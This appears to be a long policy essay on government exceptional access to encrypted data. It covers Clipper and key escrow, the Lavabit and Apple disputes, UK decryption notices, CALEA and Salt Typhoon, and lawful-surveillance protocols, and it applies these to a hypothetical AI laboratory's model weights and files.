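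Cost explains more about the poor sales. The chip was only $15 to $25, but it was special hardware from a government-approved supplier. By the 1990s programmers could add encryption to a product in software at almost no cost. Zimmermann's PGP was free, although several of Jarvis and Martin's interviewees remembered it as too difficult for most people. NIST estimated that the escrow system would cost $14 million to set up and $16 million a year to run. Although small for a national programme, this was a lot to spend on a few thousand telephones.

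NIST received 298 comments on the proposed standard from companies and individuals, and nearly all opposed it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had collected and forwarded 225 of them, so they are better evidence of an organised campaign than of public opinion. More than 50,000 people signed a petition against Clipper.

Jarvis and Martin conclude that companies' fear of losing foreign customers was decisive. A German bank had little reason to buy a product whose keys were held in Washington, and in 1993 the Software Publishers Association counted 143 foreign encryption products on the market, against 133 American ones. Microsoft and the encryption company RSA Data Security led the lobbying. Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired the administration's committee on encryption, told Jarvis and Martin that industry had been the biggest factor, and Denning largely agreed. The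 American government had hoped to meet the objection by persuading its allies to adopt key escrow too, but in 1997 the OECD, an organisation of 29 mainly wealthy countries, declined to endorse the idea and the European Commission rejected it.

The companies' argument may have been stronger politically than commercially. Stewart Baker, the NSA's chief lawyer when the government launched Clipper, said nobody had examined the argument closely. He thought each country might have held the keys to products sold there. Turkey, for example, would have held the keys to telephones sold in Turkey. Industry did not want to try this, and nobody trusted the NSA's opinion of the market.

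The interviews have limits as evidence. They took place in 2021, more than twenty years after the events, and only about a fifth of the people approached took part. Some interviewees had lobbied against the policy and had reason to think their lobbying had worked. Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, disagreed with the others, crediting mainly court rulings and public anger over privacy. In the best-known ruling, in 1996, a federal judge in California held that source code is speech and that the export rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint on it, much as the Justice Department had advised in 1978. But a judge in Washington dismissed a similar case the same year, and McConnell said the president's briefings never mentioned the lawsuits as relevant to key escrow.

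In 1996 the National Research Council, which conducts studies for the National Academies, published a report ordered by Congress that Clipper's opponents could cite and officials found hard to dismiss. Critics had feared it would favour the chip because so many of the committee's members had worked in intelligence or law enforcement. The committee did reject the common complaint that escrowed encryption is the same as weak encryption, explaining that an escrowed system can use a strong cipher and a long key, which fully protect the user against everyone without authorised access. But it found existing policy inadequate for a society that depended on information. In the passages Jarvis and Martin quote, it recommended that no law should bar any form of encryption within the United States, that policy should follow the market more closely, and that the government should relax export controls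 step by step without abolishing them.

By the end of the decade the government had relaxed the export rules enough for ordinary products to use strong encryption without a special licence. The NSA published Skipjack in 1998. NIST's *Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994) formally remained a federal standard until October 2015. People still often cite Clipper as a warning in arguments about built-in government access, and the chipmaker Nvidia has compared proposed controls on AI chips to it.

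### The 1997 report on key recovery

While the government was promoting key recovery, eleven cryptographers and computer scientists, including Blaze, Whitfield Diffie and Ronald Rivest, examined what any such system would involve. *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson et al., 1997) examined the police's demands rather than a particular design. The police wanted quick, secret access to both messages and stored files, in a system used all over the world. The paper argued that these demands would create risks however they were met.

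Any key recovery system needs a store of keys. Thieves could steal the keys, a risk Blaze later described at the National Academies workshop, and the people who run the system could abuse it. Key recovery also removes forward secrecy, the property that someone who steals today's key cannot use it to decrypt earlier conversations. A secure telephone can delete its key when a call ends, so that nobody can later decrypt a recording of the call. Key recovery prevents this because someone has to keep the key in case police ask for it.

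Abelson and colleagues also counted more than 800 encryption products and over 17,000 American law enforcement agencies that might ask for keys, and they expected 100 million internet users by 2000. Every email and secure web session would produce a key that somebody might have to recover. Regulations at the time gave a recovery centre two hours, day or night, to check the requesting official's identity and the court order, find the right key and deliver it safely. They concluded that nobody knew how to build such a system securely, and that it might cost many billions of dollars.

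The Center for Democracy and Technology, an industry-funded group, had coordinated the report by Abelson and colleagues. Jim Dempsey, who worked at the Center, told Jarvis and Martin that the report stopped the government from asking people to trust its technical judgement. Jarvis and Martin doubt that technical objections had much effect, because officials could accept that escrow added some risk and still think it worth taking. The report did not estimate how likely keys were to be stolen, so it could not settle whether the officials were right. Members of Abelson's group returned to the subject with new colleagues in *Keys Under Doormats* (2015).

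Much of the 1997 argument would be weaker if applied to a handful of AI laboratories. If Tarn and four competitors had to deposit the keys to their stored files, the escrow office would deal with five companies and perhaps one government agency. Its staff could know every authorised official by sight, which Abelson and colleagues thought workable inside a business but impossible for thousands of police forces. The office would hold far fewer keys and would not have to fit one system to hundreds of products or dozens of countries. An inspector could probably wait a day for a key, so staff would have time to question a suspicious request. The total cost would also be much lower, though each laboratory might find its share high.

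Some of the other objections depend on secrecy or on the kind of data, and have little to do with scale. Police do not want a suspect to know that they have a key, but an inspectorate could tell Tarn each time it used one, so Tarn could complain about misuse. Losing forward secrecy matters for messages between Tarn's engineers, because the keys to those messages could otherwise be deleted when a conversation ends. It matters less for Heron's weights, because Tarn must keep a key to those as long as it wants to use the model.

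Theft might be more dangerous with only five laboratories. A stolen Clipper unit key would have exposed one telephone's calls, and only to a thief who had recordings of them. With a stolen key to Heron's weights, anyone who had a copy of the encrypted file could obtain a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and the same office would hold the keys to four other companies' models. Splitting the keys between two agencies would help, as it did for Clipper, until an inspector combined the shares to read something.

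## Orders to hand over keys or plaintext: Lavabit, Apple and British law

A government that has not collected keys in advance can still order someone who holds a key to use it or surrender it. In the summer of 2013 a federal court in Virginia ordered Lavabit, an email company in Texas with about 400,000 customers, to surrender the private keys that protected its connections. Monteiro cites this order, made during the hunt for Edward Snowden, as a sign that the disputes of the 1990s had never really ended.

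### Lavabit's private keys

Ladar Levison, Lavabit's owner, advertised it as a service whose own staff could not read customers' mail. For paying customers, Lavabit encrypted stored messages so that only the customer's password could unlock them. But customers had to send that password to Lavabit's servers over a web connection, and the company protected all customers' connections with the same private key. Anyone who had that key and could tap the company's line could read messages as they passed and capture the passwords that unlocked the stored ones.

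The FBI at first asked only to record data about the messages of one account, such as their times and senders, but not their contents. A magistrate judge allowed this in June. Levison told agents that he could get past the encryption but did not want to defeat his own system. He later offered to collect the data himself for $3,500. Prosecutors refused, because they wanted the data in real time and would have had to trust him to supply all of it. They obtained a warrant for the keys instead. At a hearing on 1 August they assured the judge that the FBI's equipment would filter out every other customer's traffic and that no agent would look at it. The judge accepted these assurances, though Lavabit had no way to check them.

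Levison delivered the keys the next day as an 11-page printout in type so small that most of it was illegible. The court fined him $5,000 a day until he produced a usable electronic copy, which he did after two days. He closed the company on 8 August, so the FBI probably had little new traffic to decrypt. A federal appeals court upheld the penalty in 2014, mainly because Levison had not raised his legal objections properly in the lower court. The appeals court did not decide whether the government may take a key that protects 400,000 people to watch one of them.

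### The FBI and Apple in 2016

In December 2015 a married couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI had an iPhone that one of them had used for work, and the local government that owned it had agreed to a search. Agents did not know the passcode and could not try every possibility, because the phone made users wait longer after each run of wrong guesses and might erase its data after ten.

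In February 2016 a magistrate judge ordered Apple to write a version of the phone's operating system that would switch off the erasure and the delays and let the FBI enter passcode guesses by computer. Each guess would still take about 80 milliseconds, a limit Apple had built into the hardware. At that rate a computer could try all 10,000 four-digit passcodes in about 13 minutes, or all six-digit ones in about 22 hours.

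The FBI could not write this software itself, because an iPhone accepts an operating system only if Apple has signed it with a private key. The government wanted Apple to use the key rather than hand it over. In a footnote to a brief that March, prosecutors said they had expected Apple to find a demand for the key less palatable. They said Apple could hand over its source code and signing key if it preferred, and cited the Lavabit ruling.

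Apple replied that the order went beyond the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets courts issue orders needed to carry out their decisions. It also argued, as Monteiro recounts, that the burden was unconstitutional and that forcing it to write code was compelled speech. A judge in Brooklyn accepted the argument about the Act in a separate drug case, but his decision did not bind other courts. The California court never ruled, because the government announced the day before the hearing that a third party had shown it another way into the phone, and dropped the case a week later.

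Breaking into the phone meant Apple did not have to write the software, but it depended on a flaw that Apple did not know about and so could not fix. In 2018, two senior specialists at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, warned that hacking a suspect's device conflicts with demands that governments disclose every vulnerability they find, according to The Record's *Apple launches new legal challenge against UK over iCloud access*.

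### Section 49 notices in Britain

American prosecutors had to rely on a law from 1789, but Britain passed one specifically about encrypted data in 2000. Part III of the *Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000* lets officials serve a "section 49 notice", which orders someone to make encrypted data readable. Part III came into force in October 2007, according to the Open Rights Group's *Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000/Part III*. Officials must already have the data lawfully or expect to get it, so they cannot use a notice to search for files they have never found. They must also have reasonable grounds to believe that someone has the key, that a notice is necessary and proportionate, and that they have no other practical way to read the data.

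Any public authority can apply to serve a notice. Under the Home Office's code of practice, *Investigation of Protected Electronic Information* (2018), a judge can always give permission. A police superintendent can give it for some material that officers seized without a warrant, and a government minister can give it for intercepted messages. In every case the authority must first get written advice, normally from the National Technical Assistance Centre, which decrypts data for the police and intelligence services. If the key belongs to a company, officials should normally consult the company and serve the notice on one of its senior officers. They can bypass that person if, for example, he or she is a suspect.

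Plaintext is usually enough. Someone who has received an ordinary notice can decrypt the data and hand it over, or can choose to supply the key instead. Officials can insist on the key only in special circumstances, and a police force needs its chief officer's permission. The code's examples include:

- officials doubt the honesty of the person or company;
- an earlier disclosure was demonstrably incomplete;
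- the case is exceptionally urgent and the holder cannot decrypt the data in time;
- the password may itself be evidence, perhaps because only one person would have chosen it.

Even then, the recipient can choose which key to surrender, provided that it opens the data described in the notice. Officials can never demand a key that its owner has used only for electronic signatures. American prosecutors suggested that they might demand Apple's signing key, but British police could not have made that demand under section 49.

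The rules for storing a surrendered key resemble the precautions for Clipper. Officials may keep it on a USB stick but not on a laptop that could connect to a network, and no one should be able to access it alone. They must destroy their records of the key once they no longer need the key. A person who loses money because officials failed to protect a key can sue.

Anyone who knowingly disobeys a notice faces up to two years in prison, or five in cases involving national security or the indecency offences against children that the Act lists. The police, the tax authority and the intelligence services can order the recipient to keep the notice secret if they need to hide how they obtained the data. Breaking that secrecy carries up to five years, even in ordinary cases where disobeying the notice carries only two. The recipient can consult a lawyer, and can stop using the surrendered key as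 long as the reason stays secret.

The few published figures suggest that officials rarely used the power at first and that most people who received notices did not comply. EDRi's *People convicted in UK for refusing to surrender cryptographic keys*, which summarises an early official report, lists 26 applications, 17 of which were approved. Officials served 15 notices, and 11 people failed to comply. Prosecutors charged seven and had won two convictions, though some of the other cases may not have finished. The Interception of Communications Commissioner (2016) reported that ministers issued no notices for intercepted material in 2015. How use has changed since then is unclear. IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) counts 363,656 warrants and authorisations for 2024, but its breakdown by type has no line for section 49 notices.

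Convicting someone for withholding a password does not give the police access to the files. In 2010 a court jailed Oliver Drage, a 19-year-old, for 16 weeks because he would not reveal a 50-character password, and the police still could not read his computer. Someone whose files would prove a crime that carries a sentence of more than five years has a good reason to stay silent.

### Technical capability notices

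A section 49 notice is no use against a company that has never had the key. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 gave the Home Secretary the power to issue a technical capability notice, which can require a communications company to build or keep the means to answer future warrants. The notice can also require the company to remove encryption that it has applied itself. CADE's *Apple challenges UK order on access to encrypted iCloud data* stresses that such a notice does not authorise anyone to read a particular account, for which officials still need a separate warrant.

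The Home Secretary must consult the company and consider the cost, the number of users and whether the change is technically feasible. A Judicial Commissioner, who is a current or former senior judge, must then approve the notice. The company may not reveal the notice's existence without permission. It can ask the Home Secretary to review the notice, and it need not make the disputed changes during the review. The Home Secretary must get advice from a technical board and a Judicial Commissioner as part of the review. Under a 2024 amendment, the company may not introduce new protections during the review that would reduce the government's existing access. The company can also take its case to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, an independent court that hears complaints about surveillance.

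### The dispute over Apple's cloud storage

Apple's iCloud service stores copies of what people keep on their phones and computers. By default, Apple holds the keys to most of this data and can decrypt it when it receives a valid legal request. Users who turn on a feature called Advanced Data Protection keep the keys to their backups, photos, notes and several other kinds of data on their own devices, so Apple cannot read that data.

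On 7 February 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that the Home Office had given Apple a technical capability notice about this feature. FIPR's *explainer of the issues posed by the Home Office Technical Capability Notice* (2025), written by critics of the order, describes it as covering Apple's users worldwide. Later that month Apple stopped offering the feature to new users in Britain, and soon afterwards brought a case before the tribunal.

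Most of what is public about the notice's contents comes from the press. In August 2025 Computer Weekly reported on a tribunal document that described an order covering all data in iCloud, including data without the extra protection. The document rested on "assumed facts", which a court accepts for the sake of argument to let lawyers debate the law in public, so it did not confirm what the order said. That month Tulsi Gabbard, then the US Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for a "back door" to Americans' data. The *Financial Times* then reported that the Home Office had issued a new order in September. Henrys wrote in *Apple launches new legal challenge* that this order did not apply to American users.

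The British government would neither confirm nor deny any of this. It tried to keep the existence of Apple's case secret, but the tribunal refused in April 2025. The tribunal later dismissed that case because of an unspecified "change of circumstances", and Apple brought a second one in July 2026. The campaign groups Privacy International and Liberty had meanwhile started their own. Two members of the US Congress alleged in a letter to the tribunal that Britain had let Apple brief the American vice-president and attorney general but had forbidden it to discuss the details with Congress.

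The first official confirmation came in an Investigatory Powers Tribunal (2026) judgment on 19 November 2026. The News International's *UK tribunal confirms government order requiring access to Apple data* quotes the tribunal's finding that the Home Office had given Apple a technical capability notice and had not shown that admitting this would harm national security. Some reports went further than the ruling, such as Digitec's *iCloud backdoor*, which stated that the tribunal had confirmed an order to bypass iCloud's encryption. The tribunal postponed deciding whether the government must reveal what the notice requires, so at the end of 2026 its terms and the users it covers had not been officially confirmed.

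The tribunal has not yet considered whether the notice is lawful, and the parties expect a hearing in the first half of 2027. According to Digitec, Apple argues, among other things, that the Act does not let ministers dictate which security features a company offers and that the government did not consult properly. The judges may hear some of the case in a closed session without Apple. At the September 2026 hearing, a lawyer appointed by the tribunal argued in support of Apple and the campaign groups in the closed session, which neither could attend.

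TechRadar's *'A victory for privacy:' UK forced to confirm Apple’s encryption backdoor order* reports that Advanced Data Protection was still unavailable in Britain after the ruling, though iMessage and FaceTime kept their end-to-end encryption. Apple maintains that it has never built a backdoor or master key, but The Record suggests that withdrawing Advanced Data Protection amounted to compliance for British users. Both can be true, because without the feature Apple holds the keys and can decrypt a customer's backup when it receives a warrant, so it did not have to build anything new.

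### Plaintext and keys compared

A plaintext requirement looks milder than a key disclosure order because officials receive only the data they name. It would have been milder for Lavabit. If prosecutors had accepted Levison's offer, they would have received data about one account, and every other customer's password would have stayed secret. The Home Office also treats plaintext as the less intrusive choice. Before demanding a key, British officials must consider what else it protects and how disclosing it would affect the owner's business.

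A company that holds no key can satisfy a key disclosure order by explaining that it has nothing to hand over. If the law requires it to produce plaintext anyway, it must redesign or withdraw its product, and every customer who relied on the old design loses protection, including people whom no official suspects. The FBI's 2016 demand on Apple fell between these two cases, because the FBI wanted the contents of a single phone but Apple would have had to create software that could help open others.

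Officials also have to trust whoever supplies the plaintext. Suppose police have seized an encrypted copy of Tarn's memo about training Heron and ask the laboratory to decrypt it. Tarn could leave out a page. With the key, the police could decrypt the whole memo themselves, but they could also open every other file encrypted with the same key.

Tarn could avoid most of this conflict by giving each file its own key and encrypting those keys with a master key that never leaves the company. It could then hand over only the memo's key. British law allows the recipient of a notice to choose any key that opens the data the notice covers. The police could check that they had the complete memo without being able to read anything else. A laboratory that expects inspections would therefore have good reason to organise its keys this way in advance.

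A regulator with a legal power to inspect AI laboratories could probably also use section 49. The Act covers data that officials obtain under any statutory power, and a notice may be used to make such a power effective even if nobody suspects a crime. An ordinary regulator would need a judge's permission and could not order Tarn to keep the notice secret. It would still have to know that a file existed and be able to obtain a copy. Section 49 would not apply to the twelve researchers' paper notebook because it is not electronic data.

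### Forgotten and destroyed keys

A court can't directly check whether someone remembers a password, so British law handles the question through the burden of proof. If prosecutors show that someone once had the key, the court presumes that the person still has it. If the defendant presents enough evidence to put that in doubt, prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant still had the key. An engineer at Tarn who last opened a file three years ago might point to that gap, but raising doubt would be much harder for one who opened it the day before the police arrived.

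Someone who once had the key but no longer does must still disclose any information that would make it easier to recover the key or read the data, such as a password hint or the location of a backup. If Tarn had split its key among five directors so that any three could open the file, officials could serve notices on three of them.

The legal effect of destroying a key depends on when it was destroyed. Anyone who receives a notice calling for a key must disclose any key they possess when the notice arrives, so deleting it the next day is no defence. If Tarn deleted the key a month before the notice, it has nothing to surrender under section 49, though its staff might have committed another offence if they deleted it to obstruct an investigation they knew about. Routine deletion, such as a messaging program's removal of each conversation's key, is easier to defend, and the Home Office acknowledges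 that users often never know such keys. Tarn would need only enough evidence of the deletion to raise a doubt, and prosecutors would then have to prove that it still had the key. They might struggle, because the police could not tell whether Tarn had kept a copy on a hidden drive.

American courts can jail people for contempt until they obey an order, which is especially harsh on someone who really has forgotten a password. Francis Rawls, a former Philadelphia police sergeant whom investigators suspected of possessing child abuse images, said he could not remember the passwords to two encrypted drives. He spent more than four years in jail without being convicted of a crime. In 2020 an appeals court ordered his release because federal law limited such confinement to 18 months.

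### The right not to incriminate oneself

A suspect who reveals a password may give the police the evidence they need for a conviction. In *R v S and A* (2008), two men argued before the Court of Appeal in England that section 49 notices violated their right not to incriminate themselves. The court compared a key to a blood sample, because both exist whatever their owner wants. It recognised that knowing the key could itself be incriminating, because it might link a defendant to illegal files. But it held that a trial judge could deal with any unfairness by excluding that evidence, so the men had to comply.

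American judges have disagreed about the same question under the Fifth Amendment, which protects people from having to testify against themselves. Pennsylvania's highest court held in 2019 that a suspect could refuse to reveal a password, because that would disclose the contents of his mind. New Jersey's highest court reached the opposite result in 2020, reasoning that the authorities already knew that the phones belonged to the defendant and that he knew the passcodes, so disclosing the passcodes would tell the authorities little.

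The protection is weaker for a laboratory than for an individual suspect. American companies have no Fifth Amendment right against self-incrimination, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that an employee in charge of a company's records must produce them even if they incriminate that employee. Tarn therefore could not use the Fifth Amendment to refuse to decrypt its memo. Its researchers might be able to refuse to reveal a password that existed only in their memories. In 2015 a federal judge in Pennsylvania let two former bank employees withhold the passcodes to phones that the bank owned, because they had chosen the codes and the bank had kept no record of them.

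## Wiretap access built into networks: CALEA, Athens and Salt Typhoon

Lavabit and Apple had designed their systems before any court ordered them to help, but American telephone companies have had to prepare for such orders since 1994, when Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA). Police used to tap a telephone by attaching a recorder to the suspect's line. Matt Blaze recalled at the National Academies workshop in 2016 that after networks became digital, Congress made the companies give police a connection instead.

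### What CALEA requires

Under CALEA, a company must be able to pick out one subscriber's calls and copy them, supply data such as the numbers dialled, and send both to the police at another location. It must do this without alerting the subscriber or exposing anyone else's calls. Under section 105, an interception on the company's premises needs a court order or other lawful authority, and one of the company's employees must switch it on, so police cannot start a tap from their own offices.

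Congress passed CALEA during the Clipper dispute, but the Act required companies to decrypt calls only if they had supplied the encryption themselves and held the key. In 2005 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the companies, extended the Act to broadband providers and to internet calling services that connect to the telephone network. The Act still does not cover messaging services such as WhatsApp.

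### The Athens wiretaps

For ten months in 2004 and 2005, someone tapped the mobile phones of about 100 senior members of the Greek government, including the prime minister and the heads of the defence and justice ministries. *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015) describes how this became possible. Vodafone Greece had bought a telephone switch, the machine that routes calls, from Ericsson. Vodafone had not paid for a wiretapping feature, but an upgrade in 2003 added one anyway. Because the company had never arranged to use the feature, it lacked the accompanying auditing tools.

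Someone without legal authority turned the feature on. Vodafone discovered the taps only because some text messages failed to arrive. When Abelson and colleagues wrote, experts understood how the intruders had gained access, but nobody knew who they were. Vodafone might have found the taps much sooner with auditing in place, so the affair is clearer evidence against installing a wiretap feature carelessly than against such features in general.

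Auditing would have helped less against dishonest staff. Between 1996 and 2006, insiders at Telecom Italia apparently enabled the tapping of 6,000 people, including judges, journalists, politicians and business leaders. The motive seems to have been money, possibly through blackmail. CALEA's rule that an employee must start each wiretap protects customers from police overreach, but it relies on the employee's honesty.

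### Salt Typhoon

In autumn 2024, American newspapers reported that hackers working for the Chinese state had broken into several US telephone and internet companies. Microsoft calls the group Salt Typhoon. *Chinese carriers never left US networks, House report says* (Constantin, 2026) names AT&T, Verizon and Lumen among the victims, and The Record's *Chinese telcos maintain deep US presence despite Salt Typhoon links* puts the total at at least nine American companies.

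In a joint statement that November, the FBI and CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, confirmed that the hackers had stolen customers' call records and intercepted the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics. The hackers had also copied some of the information that American authorities had requested under court orders. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* that the hackers reached the systems companies use to carry out wiretap orders.

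A list of wiretaps can be more useful to a spy than the calls. The CSIS testimony *Communications Networks Safety and Security*, which relied on early press reports, warned that China could have seen intelligence wiretap orders and learned which of its agents the United States had detected. Those agents could then have fled or given false information to whoever was listening.

It is less clear that CALEA let the hackers in. EPIC (2025), a privacy group, argued that the attack succeeded by exploiting the system the Act had required. A senior FBI official had said in December 2024 that wiretap systems were only one of several targets and that the hackers' aims were "much broader", according to Nextgov's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024). The FBI depends on CALEA and has reason to defend it, but the FCC's later *Protecting the Nation’s Communications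 Systems from Cybersecurity Threats* (2025) fits the FBI's account better than EPIC's, because it attributes the break-ins to publicly known software flaws and other avoidable weaknesses. On the public evidence, the hackers reached the wiretap systems after breaking into the networks by other routes.

That finding came in an order that loosened the rules. In January 2025 the FCC had ruled that section 105 also requires companies to secure their networks against intruders. In November, under new leadership, it withdrew the ruling, arguing that a law about wiretaps in one part of a network could not support security rules for every part, and that companies had already agreed to fix vulnerable equipment faster and share more information about attacks. Commissioner Gomez dissented, writing in *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez* (2025) that few incentives force companies to fix the weaknesses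 the hackers had used. American companies must still maintain wiretap access, but the FCC no longer reads CALEA as requiring them to secure the rest of the network.

In February 2026, an FBI official called the threat from Salt Typhoon "still very much ongoing", CyberScoop (2026) reported. In August, *Stranger Pings* (2026), a report by the House Select Committee on China, found that three Chinese state-owned carriers had kept equipment and connections in the United States after losing their licences. It also found that internet routes to some of the hackers' servers had passed through one carrier's network. The committee did not treat this as proof that the carriers' American staff had taken part.

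The government's side of the wiretap system was also vulnerable. On 17 February 2026 the FBI began investigating unusual activity on a network it uses to manage wiretaps and other surveillance. The network was unclassified, according to Security Boulevard's *FBI is Investigating the ‘Sophisticated’ Hack of Its Surveillance System* (2026). It held personal details of people under investigation and records of whom they had called, though Security Magazine notes that such records do not include what was said. Insurance Journal's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026) reports that the Justice Department classed the breach as a "major incident" in March.

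### The argument of "Keys Under Doormats"

*Keys Under Doormats*, by fifteen computer scientists, responded to calls from the FBI's director, James Comey, and the British prime minister, David Cameron, for access to encrypted messages and phones. The paper gave four main reasons to expect harm from such access, and cited Athens and Telecom Italia as evidence. Salt Typhoon came nine years later and is a fairer test, because the scientists could not have chosen their argument to fit it.

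All these incidents involved systems that deliver plaintext, whereas the proposals mostly concerned keys. A telephone company can already hear ordinary calls, so a hacker deep inside its network may not need the wiretap system to listen. An escrow store holds keys to data that would otherwise stay unreadable, so a thief would gain more from breaking into one than from breaking into a wiretap system, but would also need a copy of the encrypted data.

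Every feature added to a program can interact with the others and create a flaw. Programmers already struggle with ordinary encryption. The "Heartbleed" bug, a missing check in a widely used program, went unnoticed for two years and left 17 per cent of websites open to data theft. Police access would add more code to products from hundreds of thousands of developers, and outsiders could not easily test a feature designed for secret use.

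The Athens case supports this premise well, since the intruders used a feature that its owner had not ordered and could not monitor. Abelson and colleagues also report that the NSA found security problems in every switch built for lawful wiretapping that was submitted for testing. Salt Typhoon is weaker evidence, because the known weaknesses in the companies' equipment would have been dangerous even without CALEA. The premise also applies to escrowed keys, which need more machinery than a wiretap. At Tarn, engineers would have to secure only one connection for inspectors, but far fewer people would look for flaws in it than in a popular phone.

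Escrow would remove forward secrecy, as the group had warned in 1997, because someone would have to keep the keys. If keys are stored for a year so that police can read past messages, a thief who steals them can read a year of messages too. *Keys Under Doormats* adds that many modern systems use the same key to encrypt a message and to prove that nobody has altered it, so anyone who obtains the key during a conversation can forge messages as well as read them.

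None of the incidents tests this premise directly, because ordinary telephone calls have no such keys to keep. The nearest parallel is the theft of call records, which shows that hackers will take years of stored data if it is there. But telephone companies keep those records largely for their own business. The case for forward secrecy is based on how encryption works and does not depend on Salt Typhoon.

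**Concentrated targets.** The group repeated its 1997 warning that a store of keys would attract thieves. Engineers normally keep such valuable keys offline or divide them among several holders, but the paper argued that police wanted access too quickly for either precaution to be practical. It also pointed out that Chinese hackers had already broken into Google and reached a database of accounts under American surveillance.

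The later evidence is strongest on this point. Salt Typhoon reached several companies' wiretap systems, and the FBI breach exposed information gathered in one place from many investigations. Those systems had to be online to work, but an escrow office need not be. Clipper's key shares were stored on floppy disks in safes. An office that could wait a day for a key would be harder to steal from than a wiretap system that must respond at once, and the same would apply to a regulator with access to model weights. The regulator would still need to protect its list of inspections, because a rival could learn from it which laboratory had worried officials and why.

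**Which governments get access.** If the United States can demand a way into every messaging service, Britain and China can demand one too. A company would have to decide whose orders to obey when a user in one country writes to a user in another. *Keys Under Doormats* considered jurisdiction perhaps the greatest obstacle to such access. Foreign customers might also stay away, as American companies had feared with Clipper.

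The wiretap incidents provide little evidence about conflicts between governments over access, because the intruders took access without asking any company to recognise their authority. Britain's dispute with Apple, in which the American government objected on behalf of its own citizens, is better evidence. Telephone networks largely avoid such conflicts because each country regulates the equipment on its own territory. A regulator that inspected only laboratories in its own country could avoid many of them too, unless a laboratory kept its files or customers' data abroad.

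### The investigators' reply

Police answer that refusing access also has drawbacks. Comey argued in 2014 that investigators with a valid court order increasingly could not get the evidence the order entitled them to. He thought it safer to design access into a product from the start than to improvise when an order arrived. At the National Academies workshop, Richard Littlehale said police did not expect access to everything and only wanted to improve on the current situation. He asked why the public accepted some companies as secure even though they could read their customers' data, while other companies insisted that only the user should be able to read it.

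Officials have damaged the case for access by exaggerating. In 1992 an FBI unit predicted that within three years no more than 40 per cent of wiretapped conversations would be intelligible. That did not happen, and *Keys Under Doormats* argues that police surveillance had improved since. In 2017 the Justice Department said the FBI had about 7,500 devices it could not open, but the bureau later cut that figure to between 1,000 and 2,000. Even that many devices could involve many serious crimes, and the figure excludes phones held by local police.

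Some of the critics' concessions help the police more. Blaze accepted that engineers had already built exceptional access into certain applications at an acceptable cost. Abelson and colleagues wrote that key escrow works "tolerably well" for companies in a reasonably well-regulated industry within one country. Their example was a fraud investigator who needs to read a London trader's laptop and can have a decryption notice served on the chief executive of the trader's bank. Five AI laboratories under one regulator would be more like that bank than like the world's smartphones.

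*Decrypting the Encryption Debate*, a 2018 National Academies study, offered legislators a framework of questions instead of a verdict: how well a proposed scheme would help the police, what it would cost, how it would ensure that only authorised officials had access, and what would happen to the data of people who were not suspects. It treated stored data and live communications differently. Police need physical possession of a phone to open it, but reading messages in transit requires remote access, which adds complexity and risk. A separate working group of academics and former officials reached a similar conclusion in 2019. It thought access to stored data deserved more discussion but found no promising approach for live communications.

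### Lawful-surveillance protocols

Some cryptographers have tried to answer the security objections with better designs, which Monteiro calls lawful-surveillance protocols. These procedures use cryptography as well as law to limit what officials can read.

One of the earliest proposals responded to a 2010 investigation in which the FBI was looking for a gang that had robbed banks in three cities. The FBI obtained lists of the phones that had connected to masts near each robbery and looked for numbers that appeared on all three. This led to an arrest, but the FBI had also collected data on 149,999 people. Cryptographers proposed keeping the lists encrypted while a program compared them. The FBI would receive only the numbers common to all three, and the phone company would not learn what the FBI was looking for.

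Opening a locked phone is harder. Stefan Savage proposed storing the means to unlock each phone inside the phone itself, so there would be no central store of keys. Police would have to seize the phone, hold it for a set period and get the manufacturer's authorisation. The phone would then display a notice that someone had tried to unlock it. Having to hold each phone for that period would make secret or mass searches difficult.

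Ray Ozzie's similar plan had no delay or notice, and Eran Tromer found a way to abuse it as soon as he saw it presented. In his attack, a criminal steals a victim's phone and lets the police seize a fake one that displays the stolen phone's identifying code. The police send that code to the manufacturer and type the unlocking code they receive into the fake. The fake then sends the unlocking code to the criminal, who uses it to unlock the stolen phone.

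Both plans leave the manufacturer guarding a very valuable key. Savage compared it to the key manufacturers already use to sign software updates. The cryptographer Matthew Green objected that a company might sign updates once a month, while police requests would arrive every day and more employees would need to use the unlocking key. Mayank Varia suggested answering requests only as often as the company issues updates. That might be too slow for police, but an inspectorate that needed Tarn's files a few times a year could probably accept it.

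Other designs try to control who can approve access or how often officials can afford it:

- In "judge, jury and encryptioner", a group of custodians such as courts and charities must approve a request. Police must then find randomly chosen people whose devices are also needed to unlock the phone. The scheme fails if police can coerce the custodians and jurors in secret.
- "Crumple zones" make each message possible to decrypt but very expensive. Breaking into the system at all would cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more, and each message would then cost between $1,000 and $1 million. At $10,000 each, 100 messages would cost another $1 million, but a million messages would cost $10 billion. Nothing in the design checks for a warrant, so a rich foreign government could pay too.
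- ARLEAS lets police decrypt a message only after a judge has authorised it and the system has published information about the authorisation in a permanent public record. A dishonest judge could still approve an improper search, but could not hide that a search had taken place.

Researchers on both sides of the dispute agree that none of these proposals is ready for use on billions of phones. Savage calls his own work preliminary. Critics worry that officials will cite unfinished research as proof that safe access is possible, as the US attorney general did with Ozzie's plan in 2019.

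### Privacy when access is secure

Even if cryptographers built a connection to Tarn that no thief or foreign spy could use, officials could still read what customers told its chatbot. Monteiro argues that opponents of exceptional access usually have no answer to this, because they defend privacy almost entirely as a form of security.

His argument holds even without a future breakthrough, because a government could offset the risk of an imperfect scheme by changing other laws. It might adopt Savage's design but let police search phones only when investigating crimes serious enough to justify a wiretap. Fewer searches would mean fewer opportunities for abuse, and overall security might be no worse than before. Someone who cared only about security would then have no reason to object, even though every phone owner would have to carry a device built for the police to open.

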